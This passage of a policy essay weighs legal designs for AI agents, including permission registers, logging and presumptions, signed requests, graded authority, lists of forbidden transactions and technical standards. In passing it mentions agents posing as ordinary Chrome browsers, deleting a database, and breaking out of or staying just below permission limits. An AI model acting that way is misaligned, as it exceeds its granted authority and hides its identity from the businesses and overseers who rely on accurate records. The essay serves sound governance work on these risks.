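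*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a much stricter system based on permissions. Each agent would have an entry in a register that ties it to an identified legal person, and software would check the agent's authority before every governed action. If that authority ended, the system would record how long the agent took to stop. An investigator would then know whom the agent acted for and whether it still had permission when it acted. But every company would need to maintain its entries, and the benefits across companies would depend on business partners adopting compatible systems.

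### What to keep, who may see it and what happens on breach

A statute could require a full entry for every action that uses a listed permission, including the information the agent relied on, and allow shorter entries for routine steps. This would limit the cost of logging and the amount of personal data in the log. Companies should have to keep the entries at least until the people affected can no longer sue.

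The law could also help recipients of an agent's requests keep their own evidence. Staufer and colleagues found only one product, ChatGPT Agent, that signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify where they came from. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. If the law required signatures for listed actions, an investigator could compare the company's log with independent records.

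Access should depend on the reader's purpose, as in the selective disclosure that Jenkins and colleagues recommend. After a serious incident, independent investigators may need access to everything, including the model. The International Bar Association reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single, independent AI oversight body with statutory powers. The committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, but such a body could also investigate agents.

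Fines work only if someone inspects the records, and Colorado has funded less than half of one employee's time for its new act. A rebuttable presumption against companies with missing logs needs no inspectors and costs a small business nothing until there is a dispute. But it has little effect when losses are too small to sue over. A statute would therefore need fines for repeated failures and the presumption for individual claims.

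### Limits on what an agent may do

Hacker and Holweg make six proposals, three of which would change or clarify the AI Act. They want a mandatory oversight schedule for agents in high-risk uses, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope for each review and written results. This would make it harder for a company to appoint an overseer and then ignore them, but frequent reviews could still miss most errors. Hacker and Holweg would also require developers of general-purpose models to give information to businesses that become responsible for a high-risk agent, which would help small companies that cannot examine the model themselves.

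Their other proposals would let agents make binding contracts without a person reviewing each one, but a statutory list would set out transactions that agents could not conclude, or could conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a set value, such as 1 million euros. German law already limits some human representatives in this way. For example, a general commercial agent has no automatic authority to sell the whole business or its land.

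Below those limits, an "authority traffic light" would show what each agent may do. The company would choose one of several standard grades of authority, which people dealing with the agent would see as a colour and other software would receive in machine-readable form. If the agent clearly exceeded its authority, the company would not be bound. Limits the company kept to itself would not affect anyone else.

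Hacker and Holweg discuss an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Under Hacker and Holweg's system, the chatbot could have carried a label showing that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void. This would make responsibility clearer, but the passenger might have lost the case. The label protects customers only if they notice and understand it.

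These limits would also miss two harms to people outside the contract. A refused claim for 4,000 euros is far below the suggested threshold, and deleting a database is not a legal transaction. Lawmakers could extend the list to cover both, but each addition would require people to approve acts more often, making the cost and reliability of human oversight more important.

### Leaving the detail to technical standards

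A statute could state what investigators must be able to establish from a record, and leave the fields and formats to technical standards. Engineers could then update the details without waiting for new legislation, and companies in several countries could use the same format. Small businesses would also know what to build. SMEunited, which represents small European businesses, wanted the EU's high-risk duties to start only after standards and guidance were available, according to Niestadt.

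The Commission had proposed something similar, with final deadlines in case the standards were late, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. That was probably the better choice, because companies play a large part in writing the standards and could otherwise gain time by finishing them slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement could also weaken the standards. The existing drafts may not be enough for agents, because according to a summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, they only partially address human oversight, changes in behaviour after release and transparency when several companies are involved.

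Lawmakers could reduce these risks by putting a short list of compulsory fields in the statute itself, such as the time, the action, the authority for it, the information used and any human approval. The list would apply from a fixed date, and a standard could add fields but not remove any.

| Design | Objections it largely meets | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Duties based on use | Cost for harmless uses; the need to define an agent | Unlisted uses; disputes over general-purpose products |
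| Duties based on capability | Cost for small businesses | Everyday harm; thresholds that become outdated |
| Duties based on permissions | The need to define an agent; outdated text | Attempts to stay below the limits; agents that break out |
| A presumption when logs are missing | Cost before any dispute; the need for many inspectors | Losses too small for anyone to sue |
| Graded authority and a list of forbidden acts | Uncertainty about which contracts are binding | Harm outside contracts; the cost of human approval |
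| Technical standards with fixed dates | Outdated detail; differing formats | Delay; the influence of industry |

Logging based on permissions, backed by a presumption, answers more of the objections than any other combination here. Human approval is harder to justify as a general duty and should be required only for actions that are difficult to undo or that seriously affect someone. Even then, a customer who does not suspect that a refusal was wrong will not ask for the log, so a regulator would still need enough staff to look for unreported errors.
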